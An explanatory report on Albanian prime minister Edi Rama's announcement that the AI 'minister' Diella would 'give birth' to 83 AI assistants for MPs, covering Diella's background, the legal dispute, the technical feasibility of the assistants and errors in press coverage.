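# Edi Rama's announcement that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 AI assistants for Albanian MPs

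## Diella, Edi Rama and the Albanian parliament before October 2025

In October 2025, at the Berlin Global Dialogue, a conference of political, business and academic leaders, Albanian prime minister Edi Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, each of whom would assist a member of parliament. Diella is an AI system he had given the title of minister. The remark led to headlines such as bne IntelliNews' *Albania's AI minister pregnant with 83 children, PM says*. Rama was joking but also describing a software project, so it is not immediately clear what he promised or how much of it exists.

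### A chatbot on a government portal

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun, started out as a help function on e-Albania, the government's online portal. People can reach about 95 per cent of the state's services for citizens through the portal, according to Brussels Signal (2025). AKSHI, the government's National Agency for Information Society, developed Diella with Microsoft.

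AKSHI had put a simpler chatbot on the portal a year earlier, on New Year's Eve 2023. This chatbot, Virtual Assistant 1.0, handled only typed questions. AKSHI's director said the agency had developed it through Azure OpenAI, according to SeeNews' *Albania launches virtual assistant for govt e-services*. Azure OpenAI is a Microsoft service that sells access to OpenAI's language models, which at that time included GPT-4. The customer's software sends text to the model and gets text back, so AKSHI did not need to train its own model. Its engineers wrote workflows and scripts around the model to steer how the system responds to citizens' requests.

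Diella followed on 19 January 2025, built on the same Azure platform. It could answer spoken questions aloud through an animated avatar, a woman in the traditional costume of Zadrima, a region in northern Albania. The actress Anila Bisha provided the avatar's face and voice, and later went to court over their use. Some accounts, including bne IntelliNews's, attribute the voice and avatar to a later version called "Diella 2.0", which implies that Diella began as a text-only chatbot. But A2 CNN's launch report, *"Diella", Rama presents the new virtual assistant with voice and image* (2025), describes both as present on the first day and uses "2.0" for Diella itself, which would make the text-only chatbot its predecessor.

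Diella guided users to the right service on the portal. Someone who needed a certificate but did not know its official name could describe it in everyday words at any hour, and Diella would identify the service and reply using information from the institution concerned. The portal's ordinary software still generated the documents.

The official figures should be read with that division of labour in mind. According to the Albanian government's page on Diella, the system had registered 972,000 interactions by September 2025, and 36,000 recently issued documents carried its digital seal. Brussels Signal reports 36,600 documents that Diella "helped issue" and nearly 1,000 services. An interaction may be only a single question and answer. Diella's seal shows which channel a document came through but is no evidence that a language model drafted or checked it.

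Rama wanted more than a guide from the beginning. According to the Albanian Government's text of the event, he said when presenting the first chatbot that its successor would complete the whole application for the citizen, and that he was "confident" this would be finished in the coming year, 2024. At Diella's launch in January 2025, he again said that the ability to perform services, rather than just explain them, was some months away. In October 2025, the German broadcaster DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* still described an avatar on the portal "greeting users with simple answers". The delay is modest by the standards of government IT, but it is relevant to judging Rama's later promises about Diella.

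### The title of minister

On 11 September 2025 Rama unveiled his fourth-term cabinet, which included Diella, with responsibility for all public procurement, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). In public procurement, companies bid for state contracts and officials choose the winners, which gives those officials an opportunity to take bribes. Albania has had many suspected cases of corruption on both sides of politics. Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* mentions a former mayor of Tirana in custody over government contracts, and an opposition leader, Sali Berisha, under suspicion of steering contracts to associates. Rama proposed to take the decision away from ministries "step-by-step" and give it to AI. He said public tenders would become "100% free of corruption", according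 to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025).

Nobody in the government explained how a portal assistant would come to judge bids. If the assistant matches a citizen's question to the wrong service, the user loses a few minutes. Judging bids means applying legal criteria to long technical documents. Losing companies may appeal, and someone has to be answerable for the result. DW found that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist whom DW interviewed, called it "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". Officials at AKSHI, the agency that would have to build the tender system, later became the subject of a corruption case.

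The appointment had a weaker legal basis than the title of minister suggests. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama as prime minister by decree on 12 September, and Article 2 made Rama responsible for Diella's "creation and functioning", according to Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). English versions of the next words differ. Manila Bulletin gives "Virtual Minister", while Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* gives "Ministry of Artificial Intelligence". The second reading is much easier to reconcile with the law, because a ministry is an office that a prime minister can set up and run, whereas a minister is a person who holds one.

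The president's office seemed to take a similar view. Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* reports that the office told journalists it had appointed only the prime minister, and that Article 2 gave him "a specific function" at his party's request. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement broke the constitution, he avoided calling Diella's role a ministerial post. His decree of 15 September then named 16 ministers, not including Diella. The Albanian Government's list of the sworn-in cabinet mentions Diella only in Rama's entry, among his responsibilities.

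DW points to Article 100 of the constitution, which requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that a minister "is accountable to citizens — something no algorithm can be". Two weeks after the announcement, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the watchdog AlgorithmWatch wrote in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was "not really part of the government". But the government's website calls Diella the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, and Rama used that title in parliament. It is probably fairest to say that Diella holds a title from the prime minister, who bears the legal responsibility. The dispute later reached the Constitutional Court.

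### Where the number 83 comes from

Rama's Socialist Party won 83 of the 140 seats in Albania's parliament in the election of 11 May 2025, with 53 per cent of the vote. A coalition under Berisha's Democratic Party won 50, and four smaller groups shared the other seven. These final results are from ODIHR's *Republic of Albania Parliamentary Elections 11 May 2025* (2025), the report of the international observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Since 71 votes make a majority, the Socialists can govern alone and pass most laws, but they need votes from other parties to change the constitution, which requires two thirds of the chamber.

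Rama's Socialist group holds 83 of the 140 seats in parliament. A month before his Berlin announcement, he told the new parliament that the 83 seats represented "the weight of an immense debt" to the voters, according to the Albanian Government's text of the speech. Eighty-three assistants would be enough for every Socialist member but would leave the other 57 members with none.

The opposition did not accept the election result. The Democrats held a protest on 16 May and asked the election commission to withhold certification until independent auditors had examined the votes of Albanians living abroad, who were voting from there for the first time. Officials recounted ballots in four regions and found irregularities and small errors, but no seat moved from one party to another. The most notable change, in Fier, was between two candidates on the Socialist list. The commission certified the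 results on 28 August by three votes to two.

ODIHR's observers found the election competitive and professionally run. They also found that the governing party had made widespread use of state resources in its campaign, and that there were numerous allegations of pressure on voters, especially public employees. The seat count is reliable, but these findings give some independent support to the complaint about how the Socialists won so many seats. Opposition members took their seats in parliament but were still calling the majority illegitimate when they first encountered Diella.

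### The sitting of 18 September 2025

Parliament met on 18 September to debate the new government's programme and vote on the cabinet. All 140 members were each due to speak for ten minutes, which would have taken the sitting into the following day, according to Koha's *"Rama IV" Government Formed, Parliament Again Aborted After 25 Minutes*.

Rama devoted most of his address to innovation and AI, and tied both to the aim of joining the European Union by 2030. A candidate country has to bring its laws into line with EU law, which takes a huge amount of comparison and redrafting, and Rama said Albania was the only country in its region successfully using AI to speed this up. He said Diella would play "a decisive role" in accelerating the wider use of AI in government. To support this, he announced an accelerator called AI 4, a unit for building up new ventures. It would recruit Albanian talent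 at home and abroad, set up companies with the state as a shareholder, and have the power to impose the use of AI across the administration. The government's published text of the speech does not mention tenders, which had been the whole of Diella's job a week earlier. In it, Rama did complain of "serious misunderstandings" about Diella's role. He surely caused some of these himself by describing the role so differently within eight days.

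He then asked for the floor to pass to Diella, arguing that the decree had made Diella part of his responsibility, so it could speak only during his own speaking time. Two large screens showed a video of about three minutes. Tirana Times' *Albania’s Fourth Rama Government Approved Without Debate* (2025) describes it as pre-recorded, and The Namibian's *I'm not here to replace people* notes that the origin of the speech was unclear. The address is therefore not reliable evidence of what Diella's software could do, since a person may have written all of it.

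The script was largely a reply to the constitutional objection. The avatar said that the constitution speaks of duties and accountability and "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", as translated by the Associated Press reporter Semini (2025) in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. It told members that it was there to help people, not replace them, and that it had "no personal ambition or interests". It also professed to be hurt by the word "unconstitutional" on behalf of the citizens it had served, a passage that Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* quotes at greater length. This is a weak legal answer, because the objection was that the constitution requires ministers to be human, and good conduct does not address that.

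Opposition members banged on their desks, and some made for the podium, where guards blocked their way. Others threw notebooks (according to Koha) or copies of the constitution (according to Tirana Times) towards the government benches. A five-minute recess did not calm them. The speaker, Niko Peleshi, then put the programme and the cabinet to a vote without debate. Both passed with 82 votes, one short of the full Socialist group, while the opposition boycotted the ballot. The sitting lasted about 25 minutes.

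Tirana Times called this the first time since the fall of communism that parliament had passed a governing programme without deliberation. The EU's delegation in Tirana said it was regrettable that the public had missed a full debate. Albanian Times' *Albanian parliament holds short session to approve government program and cabinet* reports that the Democrats demanded a repeat of the session and moved to dismiss the speaker, though they lacked the votes, and that the Socialists began disciplinary proceedings against two Democrats over thrown objects.

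The opposition objected to Diella on legal grounds and also claimed that it would be used to hide theft. Gazmend Bardhi, who leads the Democrats in parliament, had written before the sitting that the prime minister's "buffoonery cannot be turned into legal acts of the Albanian state". In bne IntelliNews' *Albanian PM’s presentation of AI ‘minister’ to MPs ends in chaos* (2025), the opposition member Flamur Noka accuses Rama of wanting to steal public money "without being held legally responsible". Semini observed that the opposition never explained how this would work.

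Kayser-Bril explained that rigging a tender normally requires officials and companies to collude, which is risky because people can talk and leave traces. If software that outsiders cannot audit picks the winners, someone with access could alter the code or doctor its training data to favour certain bidders, and an investigator might find nothing. The worry is reasonable, and Rama's promise of incorruptible tenders did not address it. However, it applies to a system that chooses between bids, and in mid-October DW found no evidence that Diella had any real decision-making role.

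Artan Fuga, a professor of communications and member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, thought Rama intended the quarrel. He told DW that Rama had used AI "to create a second center of attention", which left the opposition arguing about an avatar instead of the programme. This seems partly right, but Diella was not the only reason the debate was lost. Opposition members had also blocked the podium at the new parliament's first session, on 12 September, before any avatar had appeared in the chamber. On the 18th, earlier in the same speech, Rama had warned them that if they disrupted the proceedings, his side would stay only long enough to vote.

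## What Rama said in Berlin and what the assistants were to do

Five weeks after the lost debate in Tirana, Rama presented Diella to a much friendlier audience in Berlin. The Albanian Government published an English transcript of the whole conversation, which runs to several thousand words. Fewer than 200 of them, near the end, are about the 83 assistants.

### The date and the setting

Rama made the remarks on 25 October 2025. Some news reports, such as Must Share News' *Albanian PM says AI minister pregnant with 83 AI children*, give the 26th, which is probably the day the story spread. The transcript is undated, but early in the conversation the moderator mentions that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, will appear on the stage "later here today". She spoke on Saturday 25 October, according to Table.Media's *RESourceEU* (2025), and LaPresse (2025) reported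 her speech under the same date. That was also the last day of the three-day conference, which opened on the 23rd according to an August 2025 press release from ESMT Berlin, the business school that hosts it.

The moderator was Ali Aslan, a German of Turkish descent who had shared stages with Rama in several countries. The two teased each other through much of the first half, as they discussed EU membership and Donald Trump. When Aslan corrected a slip about Albania's EU talks, Rama congratulated him on "always self-improving". Aslan then introduced Diella as the first AI to take on "real ministerial responsibilities", a description that Albania's president had avoided a month earlier.

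Aslan asked Diella four questions. Diella's replies included promises of "AI squads" in every ministry, automated licensing and taxation, and early detection of corruption risks, but none mentioned parliament. Rama afterwards called the exchange Diella's first live interaction and said "we took a big risk today". It is hard to tell how live it was. Aslan introduced the last question, about how Diella liked its boss, as "not in the script", which implies that the other three were scripted, and someone may have written their answers beforehand. The reply to the last question praised Rama as "a visionary leader". A language model can produce such a reply in seconds, but a speechwriter could also have foreseen the question. The exchange is somewhat better evidence of working software than the video shown to parliament in September, but it doesn't show whether Diella could follow a debate.

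Rama joked that Diella was his daughter, "very loyal to her father", and that "she knows the party line". He added that Germany's many-coloured coalitions showed how important a party line was. He was joking about Diella's flattery and had not yet mentioned any assistants, but the joke sits awkwardly beside his later proposal to give members of parliament political advice from assistants he presented as Diella's offspring.

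### The two projects Rama described first

Before he came to the assistants, Rama explained what Diella was for. He said the project began when he phoned Mira Murati, an Albanian-born engineer who was then OpenAI's chief technology officer (Rama called her a co-founder), and asked her to help Albania join the EU faster. Rama said Albania has to adopt more than 4,000 EU laws and bylaws, and that the technical work had taken Croatia seven years. Murati's team, Albania's digital agency and Microsoft had worked on tools to finish it by 2027.

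According to Rama, the accuracy of this work had started at around 85 per cent and had since reached "98 point something". He said the government's translators considered Diella better than themselves. He did not explain whether the percentages referred to sentences or words. If they referred to sentences, a law of 200 sentences would have gone from about 30 faulty ones to three or four. That would save a lot of labour, but a lawyer would still have to read the whole text to find the mistakes. If they referred to words, many more sentences could contain a mistake. The figures are also for written law, which staff can check at their desks, and do not measure how well the same system would cope with spoken Albanian in a noisy chamber.

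The other project was an AI system for public procurement, which Rama hoped to have by the end of 2026. He said people would approve the last step, because "the final decision should always be the humans". He did not repeat the date or the remark about human decisions when he turned to the assistants, though the principle would suit them too, since an MP could ignore a suggestion.

Rama called EU law and procurement "the two main things" in progress. He did not include the assistants, so they were probably at an earlier stage than either, or at least mattered less to him.

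### The announcement

Aslan then asked whether the audience had just seen the future of politics. Rama did not really answer. He complained that Aslan was "stalking" him around the world, said he owed Aslan something for it, and offered him some news: "Diella is pregnant, and she's expecting 83 kids", each for "one member of our parliament". Tirana Post's *Rama from Berlin*, an English version from an Albanian outlet, also reports that he promised them to members of "our parliament".

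Rama did not mention the Socialist Party. Taken literally, his words would require 140 assistants, one for every seat in parliament. But the Socialists hold exactly 83 seats, and no other feature of parliament would explain the number. He most likely meant his own party's members and spoke loosely, and Must Share News also took him to mean them. This is an inference from the number, and he may have had a wider scheme in mind and used a figure he had been repeating since May.

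Rama then listed what the assistants would do. They would:

- take part in parliamentary sessions
- keep a record of everything that happened there
- inform the member
- suggest how the member should react
- have all of Diella's knowledge of EU legislation
- brief a member who had gone out for coffee and forgotten to come back

He described the coffee break in the most detail. The assistant would tell the returning member what others had said, whether anyone had mentioned his or her name, and whether to "counterattack" someone who had mentioned it "for the wrong reasons".

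"Take part" is the vaguest item. A program cannot vote or hold the floor, and even in September Diella had to use Rama's speaking time. The most sensible reading is that the assistants would receive live audio from the chamber.

Developers would normally use one language model to serve every user, although the family metaphor suggests 83 separate creations. Each member would have an account with its own instructions, stored notes and access rights, and all the accounts would draw on the same collection of laws. This is a natural way to give the "kids" all the knowledge "of their mom". Adding accounts for the other 57 members would take little extra engineering, although each would add some running costs, so a decision to give assistants only to Socialists would be political.

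### The coffee break as software

Suppose a member is out of the chamber from 11.00 to 11.20. During that time several colleagues speak, and an opposition member says that a waste bill the absent member sponsored breaks EU law. To do what Rama described, software has to complete six tasks, most of which depend on earlier ones.

An assistant first has to turn the sound into Albanian text. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Twenty minutes of speech is roughly 2,600 words, so an error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 260 mistakes. Most would be harmless, but Albanian can negate a verb with a single consonant, *s'*, and missing it would turn a denial into an admission. Northern members may also speak dialects quite different from standard Albanian, and speech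 is harder to transcribe over noise, such as the opposition's banging on desks in September.

Pfisterer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *EuroSpeech*, cite earlier work suggesting that a language typically needs at least 1,000 hours of transcribed speech before speech recognition becomes acceptable. They collected recordings from 22 European parliaments, cut them into pieces of 3 to 20 seconds, and matched each piece to the official transcript. Further training on this material reduced an existing model's word error rate by 41.8 per cent on average. Their collection includes the parliaments of Greece, Serbia and Croatia but not Albania's. Albania could build its own collection. Its parliament's editors deal with more than ten hours of recordings a day, according to Albanian Times' *Albanian Parliament to introduce AI system to transcribe parliamentary speeches and meetings*, so about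 a hundred working days would yield 1,000 hours, provided the transcripts follow the speech closely enough to match.

Next, the software has to identify who is speaking. If each desk has its own microphone, a log of which one is on will usually show this. Hecklers are harder to identify because someone else's microphone may pick up their words. The government's transcript from Berlin cuts off Diella's answer about reforming government halfway and puts the rest under Aslan's name. That mistake hardly matters, but a similar one in the waste-bill example could lead the member to attack the wrong person.

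A simple text search can miss a member's name because Albanian changes the endings of names according to their role in the sentence. Rama becomes *Ramën* as an object and *Ramës* in the possessive. The software has to recognise all the forms and distinguish people who share a surname. It should also catch indirect references such as "the sponsor of this bill", which requires a record of who sponsored each bill.

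The next step is the summary. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested how accurately five language models represented each speaker when summarising European Parliament debates. The models tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate. They represented people who had not spoken in English less faithfully, and left-of-centre parties more faithfully than others. Telling a model to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not help. Summarising each speech separately, under headings such as position, argument and proposal, and then combining the results reduced the bias against the middle, but the differences between parties and languages remained.

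These results matter for Rama's example because a member who leaves for coffee usually misses the middle of a debate. A developer could partly avoid the problem by summarising only the missed twenty minutes, one speech at a time. The study did not test Albanian, which is not an official EU language, but the language result is not encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a summary can score highly on common automatic measures even if it reverses a speaker's position. A government could therefore report a good score for a tool that sometimes makes this mistake.

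To check the claim about the waste bill, the software would search a collection of legislation for relevant passages and give them to the language model along with the question. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the MP see the source and makes the model less likely to invent law. But the search can return the wrong article or an outdated version. Albania is also still adopting the EU body of law, so the model could confuse rules that bind EU member states with those already in force in Albania.

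Last, the model has to judge whether the mention was hostile and draft a reply. It would need the member's voting record, the party's position and the ability to recognise sarcasm. There is no correct answer to test the results against. Even a perfectly accurate brief doesn't settle whether a counterattack is wise, and a tool designed to look for reasons to counterattack will probably find many.

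Errors also accumulate across the six tasks. If each task succeeded 98 per cent of the time, and failures were independent, about 89 per cent of briefs (0.98 to the sixth power) would be free of mistakes, and one in nine would contain at least one. This is only a rough guide, because real failures are not independent. Noise that garbles a word, for example, can also make the speaker hard to identify. Still, an impressive figure for a single task, such as Rama's for EU law, is weak evidence that the whole chain is reliable. The obvious safeguard is to link each claim in the brief to the moment in the recording, so that the member can listen before replying. But listening takes time, and the debate may have moved on by then.

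### What other parliaments use

Keeping a record is the most ordinary of the functions Rama listed. In September 2025 the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an association of national parliaments, held an online seminar at which Barbados, Fiji and Chile's Chamber of Deputies discussed AI transcription. The IPU's *Transforming Parliaments* (2025) reports that 41 parliaments attended, and presents the technology as a way for small parliaments to clear transcription backlogs that have troubled them for decades. The IPU's quick guide, *AI transcription in parliaments* (2025), explains how small and medium-sized parliaments can do this with readily available tools.

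Albania's parliament had already set aside €750,000 for an AI system to transcribe plenary and committee speeches, according to Euronews Albania's *MP Speeches to Be Transcribed by AI, Parliament Spends €750,000*. After several failed tenders, it awarded the contract to Dega Semos AL and a partner shortly after the May election, months before Rama went to Berlin. Rama did not mention this project. His assistants might have used its transcripts, or the government might have built a second system to do the same job.

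Tools for summarising and searching debates are less established but not unusual. *Generation of draft stenographic reports based on transcripts of parliamentary sessions* (Senate of Italy, 2024) describes a system in which a clerk selects a transcript and a language model drafts the official report in the house style. *Who Speaks Matters* (2026) goes further, presenting ParliamentRAG, an application that draws on 40,416 speeches from 608 sittings of Italy's lower house and summarises where the chamber's ten political groups stand on a topic. The application also stores who belongs to which group and who signed which act, the kind of information an Albanian assistant would need to recognise "the sponsor of this bill".

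ParliamentRAG is a research system meant to give journalists, analysts and citizens a balanced account of all sides. *ParliView* (2026) describes a similar tool that answers citizens' questions from European Parliament records. Its developers built it partly for experiments on how the length of an answer or the display of sources affects people's trust in it. Researchers were still setting up such experiments in November 2026, which suggests that nobody knows very well how far users will rely on these answers, even when they have more time to check them than an MP with half a minute before the next speaker.

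The advice is the unusual part of Rama's list. The Italian and European tools help people find out what politicians said. Rama's assistants would also tell one politician, during the sitting, how to respond to another. Human aides and party whips already do this routinely, but they work for the member or the party, while the 83 assistants would apparently be derived from a system that belongs to the government.

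### What Rama left out

Rama did not say who would build the assistants, and he gave no cost or date. He had named Microsoft and the digital agency in connection with Diella's other work, so they are the likely candidates, but that is a guess. He also did not say whether parliament, which runs its own chamber and had its own transcription contract, had agreed to the plan.

Rama also did not say who would control the data the assistants collected. An assistant would accumulate a member's questions, absences, draft replies and perhaps doubts about the party's position. Members of parliament are supposed to hold the government to account, and a Socialist thinking of voting against Rama would want to know whether anyone in his office could read those records. Dervishi's *Artificial Intelligence and “Smart Parliament”, the Case of Albania* describes a parliament that had spent three years trying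 to legislate on AI, partly because the EU required it, but general rules would not necessarily decide who controls the logs of a member's assistant.

Opposition members had a different reason to ask about access. If the assistants worked, a Socialist who stepped out for coffee would get a summary, a legal reference and a draft reply, but a Democrat would have to ask a colleague what had happened. Rama neither offered the other 57 members an assistant nor ruled it out.

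Aslan did not press him on any of this. He replied that he was fine with the idea as long as an AI Ali Aslan was not interviewing an AI Edi Rama the following year. Rama warned him not to provoke Diella and said that if the organisers invited him back he would need 83 more screens.

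## How the press and critics received the announcement

Most people who heard about the 83 assistants read only one or two quoted sentences from the conversation. Many of the quotations were slightly wrong. Most of the errors were harmless, but one gave the assistants a deadline that Rama had set for a different project.

### A quotation that passed through Albanian

In the government's transcript, Rama tells Aslan, "I owe you to share for first time that Diella is pregnant", meaning that he was sharing the news for the first time. Indian broadcaster NDTV's *AI Minister "Pregnant" With "83 Children"* quotes him as saying "So for the first time Diella is pregnant and with 83 children", which makes "first time" describe the pregnancy instead. The Tribune's *Meet Diella, the Albanian AI minister who is ‘pregnant’* repeats the altered wording, as does dev.ua's *Albania claims its AI minister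 is 'pregnant' with 86 AI babies*, which credits NDTV and gets the number wrong in its headline. The official transcript also has mistakes, but Must Share News worked from the video and quoted the sentence almost exactly as the government did.

Most likely, someone translated Rama's English into Albanian, and someone else, or a machine, translated it back. Tirana Post has the same altered sentence on its English page. Just before it, Rama seems to promise an AI "prosecution system" that will make life easier for companies, probably because the translation confused *prokurim* (procurement) with *prokurori* (prosecution). Periskopi's *Rama gives news that Sunday is "listed"* contains the same mistake and repeatedly calls Diella "Sunday", which is *e diel* in Albanian. Rama spoke English in Berlin and said neither thing.

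NDTV's source is harder to identify. NDTV and Periskopi both wrote that the assistants keep "a record" of events, while Tirana Post wrote "notes". All three may have drawn on one Albanian text, and whoever wrote it may have misheard Rama or shortened what he said.

A second change matters more: Rama said the assistants would tell a member returning from coffee "if you have to counterattack someone", but NDTV quoted him as saying "who you should counter-attack". Rama's wording leaves open whether the member should respond at all, while in NDTV's the software picks a target. Lacsina's Gulf News article, *Albania’s AI 'minister' Diella 'pregnant' with 83 digital children*, quoted the altered words from NDTV and warned about assistants that "propose counter-attacks". The warning is still reasonable, since Rama said the assistants would suggest how to react, but the quotation makes the plan sound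 more aggressive than he did.

Some outlets avoided at least some of these mistakes. bne IntelliNews credited a government statement and applied "for the first time" to the sharing of the news, though it too printed "who you should counter-attack". The Independent's *World’s first AI minister ‘pregnant with 83 children’, Albanian prime minister says* (2025) kept the "if". Ukrainian News' *In Albania, "virtual minister" Diella will "give birth" to 83 AI assistants* also kept it while relying on the Albanian outlet Shqiptarja, so translation through Albanian did not necessarily distort the meaning.

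Some reports also contain statements that nobody made in Berlin. Euronews' *Albania’s AI minister is ‘pregnant’ with 83 digital assistants, prime minister says* reports that Diella promised "she and her children" will not replace civil servants. Diella said this only of itself, before Rama had mentioned any children. ProPakistani's *World’s First AI Minister is Pregnant With 83 Kids* (2025) quotes Rama as saying that AI "is no longer science fiction". The nearest line in the transcript is Diella's statement that AI in government "is not a futuristic fantasy".

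Miller (2025), in *AI Minister Pregnant With 83 Virtual Children Says Albanian PM*, written for an Australian radio station, is the least reliable account. Miller writes that Rama spoke Albanian and called the system "100% free" for taxpayers. The quote seems to be a misremembered version of his September promise that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Miller also writes that the assistants would track members' absences for coffee, but Rama said they would help members catch up after a break and did not mention monitoring attendance.

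### A deadline from another project

In the transcript, Rama gives the end of 2026 as his target for the procurement system. Aslan then asks about the future of politics, before the assistants come up.

Tirana Post left out Aslan's question, so its sentence about the end of 2026 is followed directly by the pregnancy announcement. Periskopi moved the date from the quotation to the introduction, where it described the assistants and then wrote that Rama "hopes to finish at the end of 2026". Anyone reading that would think he meant the assistants. NDTV likewise described the assistants and then wrote that he expected "the system to be fully operational" by that date. On 26 October, Fairfax (2025) stated outright in *Albania’s AI minister is ‘pregnant’ with 83 digital children, PM announces*, a report for the entertainment site Dexerto, that the "children" would be active in parliament by the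 end of 2026. It is uncertain who copied whom, but an editor could have made this mistake without inventing anything.

The Tribune then gave the date more authority by attributing it to "the government". So did McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), a briefing by a Canadian law firm, which added that Albania's parliament would become the most "AI-monitored" in the world. The briefing cites the official transcript for the assistants' functions but gives no source for the deadline, which the transcript contradicts. Digital Watch's *Diella 2.0 set to deliver 83 new AI assistants* and TheTimes.gr's *Newly Appointed AI Minister in Albania Is “Pregnant With 83 Children”* (2025) say the assistants will help members "through 2026", which turns a completion date into a period of use. Miller announced a rollout in early 2026, with technical tests in November 2025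 and a public review of the source code, without giving a source for any of this.

None of these outlets quotes Rama or AKSHI giving a date for the assistants. Rama could have given one in 2026, when he spoke about AI in government at the Ruhr Summit, a technology conference in Bochum. In the Albanian Government's text of that speech, he describes the procurement system as still under construction and does not mention the assistants. It would therefore be unfair to treat the end of 2026 as a deadline for the assistants, though it is a fair one for the procurement system.

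### How the story spread

The X account kos_data posted a video of the announcement on 25 October, and the Dutch site GeenStijl embedded it in *Albanië, van harte!* at ten the next morning. That day Pop Base, a celebrity news account on X, posted a two-sentence version, which had nearly 3 million views by the following afternoon, according to *Albania’s AI minister ‘Diella’ announces pregnancy with 83 digital assistants* (Kaur, 2025). X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so many fewer people will have gone on to read an article.

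Pop Base wrote that Diella would "give birth" and that the assistants were for the 83 Socialist members. Rama used neither that phrase nor the party's name, but both details became common in the coverage. The Independent put "give birth" in quotation marks, and Fairfax wrote that "every member of Albania's Socialist Party" would get an assistant, though the party has far more than 83 members.

Many outlets treated the announcement as a curiosity. NDTV and The Tribune called it "bizarre", and Scottish Financial News ran it as a light closing item, titled *And finally… labour of love*. Soap Central's *First in my bloodline to read this sentence* collected jokes from social media. GeenStijl compared Albania to an uncle whose life never goes well but who has the best stories, and joked that Rama had multiplied his fight against corruption by 83. Must Share News noted that the Berlin audience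 had laughed at the word "pregnant". Siakap Keli's *Perdana Menteri Edi Rama Umum Menteri AI Albania ‘Hamil’*, a Malay report based on The Indian Express, said that Rama was joking but used the altered quotation.

bne IntelliNews, Euronews and Digital Watch treated the announcement mainly as policy. They explained fairly well what the assistants were for, but did not report a budget, a contract or any comment from parliament. A comic item can do without these. An article about a government project really needs them, and their absence should have made reporters ask whether there was a project yet.

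### Old criticism and new

Few named people criticised the 83 assistants specifically, and much of the reaction in the October articles was about Diella itself. bne IntelliNews repeated the opposition's September charge that Diella was a stunt and a cover for graft. Must Share News quoted Gazment Bardhi of the Democrats calling Diella "a virtual facade" to hide theft. SheThePeople (2025), an Indian site, quoted Sali Berisha's view, also about Diella, that the goal was "nothing more than to attract attention".

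ProPakistani reported that opposition lawmakers had mocked the new plan as "techno-theatrics", but it named none of them. Lacsina attributes nearly the same word to critics of Diella's appointment, so this may be another earlier remark presented as a reaction to the new plan. None of these reports quotes an Albanian MP from any party on whether they wanted an assistant.

The legal criticism also concerned Diella. Digital Watch called the legality "murky" because ministers must be natural persons, and TheTimes.gr made the same point under a heading about the "pregnancy announcement". But the assistants would not be ministers, and a rule about who may sit in the cabinet does not stop members from using a language model, just as they already use search engines and human aides. Top Channel's *“Diella” mbetet në qeveri, Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve* (2026) reported in October that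 the Constitutional Court had rejected a challenge by 39 MPs, but the ruling settles little about the assistants. In *The Future of AI Governance*, published the day after the Berlin event, Asllani (2025) warned of biased algorithms and cyberattacks in connection with procurement. Both risks would apply to the assistants too, especially if they stored members' private notes.

Lacsina's argument about accountability is more relevant. If the assistants summarise debates and propose replies, Lacsina writes, they will "shape how elected officials respond, argue and vote", while "accountability attaches to people, not models". Lacsina also cites The Guardian's point about Diella that handing decisions to software moves influence to whoever selects the data and writes the rules. This applies strongly to the assistants because a single instruction in a shared system could tilt the advice to 83 members,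 enough to pass most laws, whereas a human aide who gives bad advice misleads one member.

Rama's reply to such worries is that people stay in charge. At the Ruhr Summit he said that "democracy cannot be delegated to an algorithm" and that judgment, accountability and responsibility all remain human. On this view, a member who follows an assistant's poor advice is still to blame for a bad vote. But the reply doesn't address who would write the assistants' instructions, which is the harder part of the objection.

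### Spectacle, party advantage and motherhood

Nikolic is one of the few critics to address the Berlin announcement directly. In *Democracy Meets AI*, published by Carleton University in Canada, he argues that with the pregnancy joke Rama "turned an institutional reform into viral political theatre". He draws on the researcher Vera Tika's idea of "avatar democracy", in which politicians shift responsibility to digital figures that seem pure and tireless. Nina Markovic Khaze used the same idea in a November 2025 article about Diella for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Markovic Khaze contrasted the flawless avatar with citizens' everyday experience of bureaucracy and corruption, and said the project felt remote in rural areas with poor internet access. Sula (2026) went further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calling Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement.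 Markovic Khaze's and Sula's criticisms would apply to Diella even without the assistants.

Rama partly accepts the criticism that Diella is theatre. He told the Ruhr Summit that some people called her appointment "a circus", and answered that when admirers and critics shout equally loudly, "you have usually touched something very real". This argument is weak, because a successful publicity stunt would produce the same reaction. He replied more convincingly that the avatar matters less than "gov AI", a "far less photogenic" system that he said connects the state's institutions behind the scenes. Later in the speech he complained that social media reward outrage over nuance, and that someone breaking a piano draws a bigger crowd than someone playing Mozart. His Berlin appearance somewhat supports this complaint, since the pregnancy made the headlines even though he spent longer on EU law and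 procurement than on the assistants.

Named supporters of the assistants are even harder to find than named critics. Lacsina reports that Rama's defenders point to about a million interactions on e-Albania and see moving Diella closer to the core of the state as the logical next step. But helping people find a certificate is weak preparation for advising a politician in a debate. A stronger case would start from Rama's remark in Bochum that joining the EU involves more than 100,000 pages of European rules. Members have to vote on the resulting laws, but few can read more than a fraction of the material, so an assistant that explained bills accurately would help them. Rama made this argument for the administration but did not extend it to parliament.

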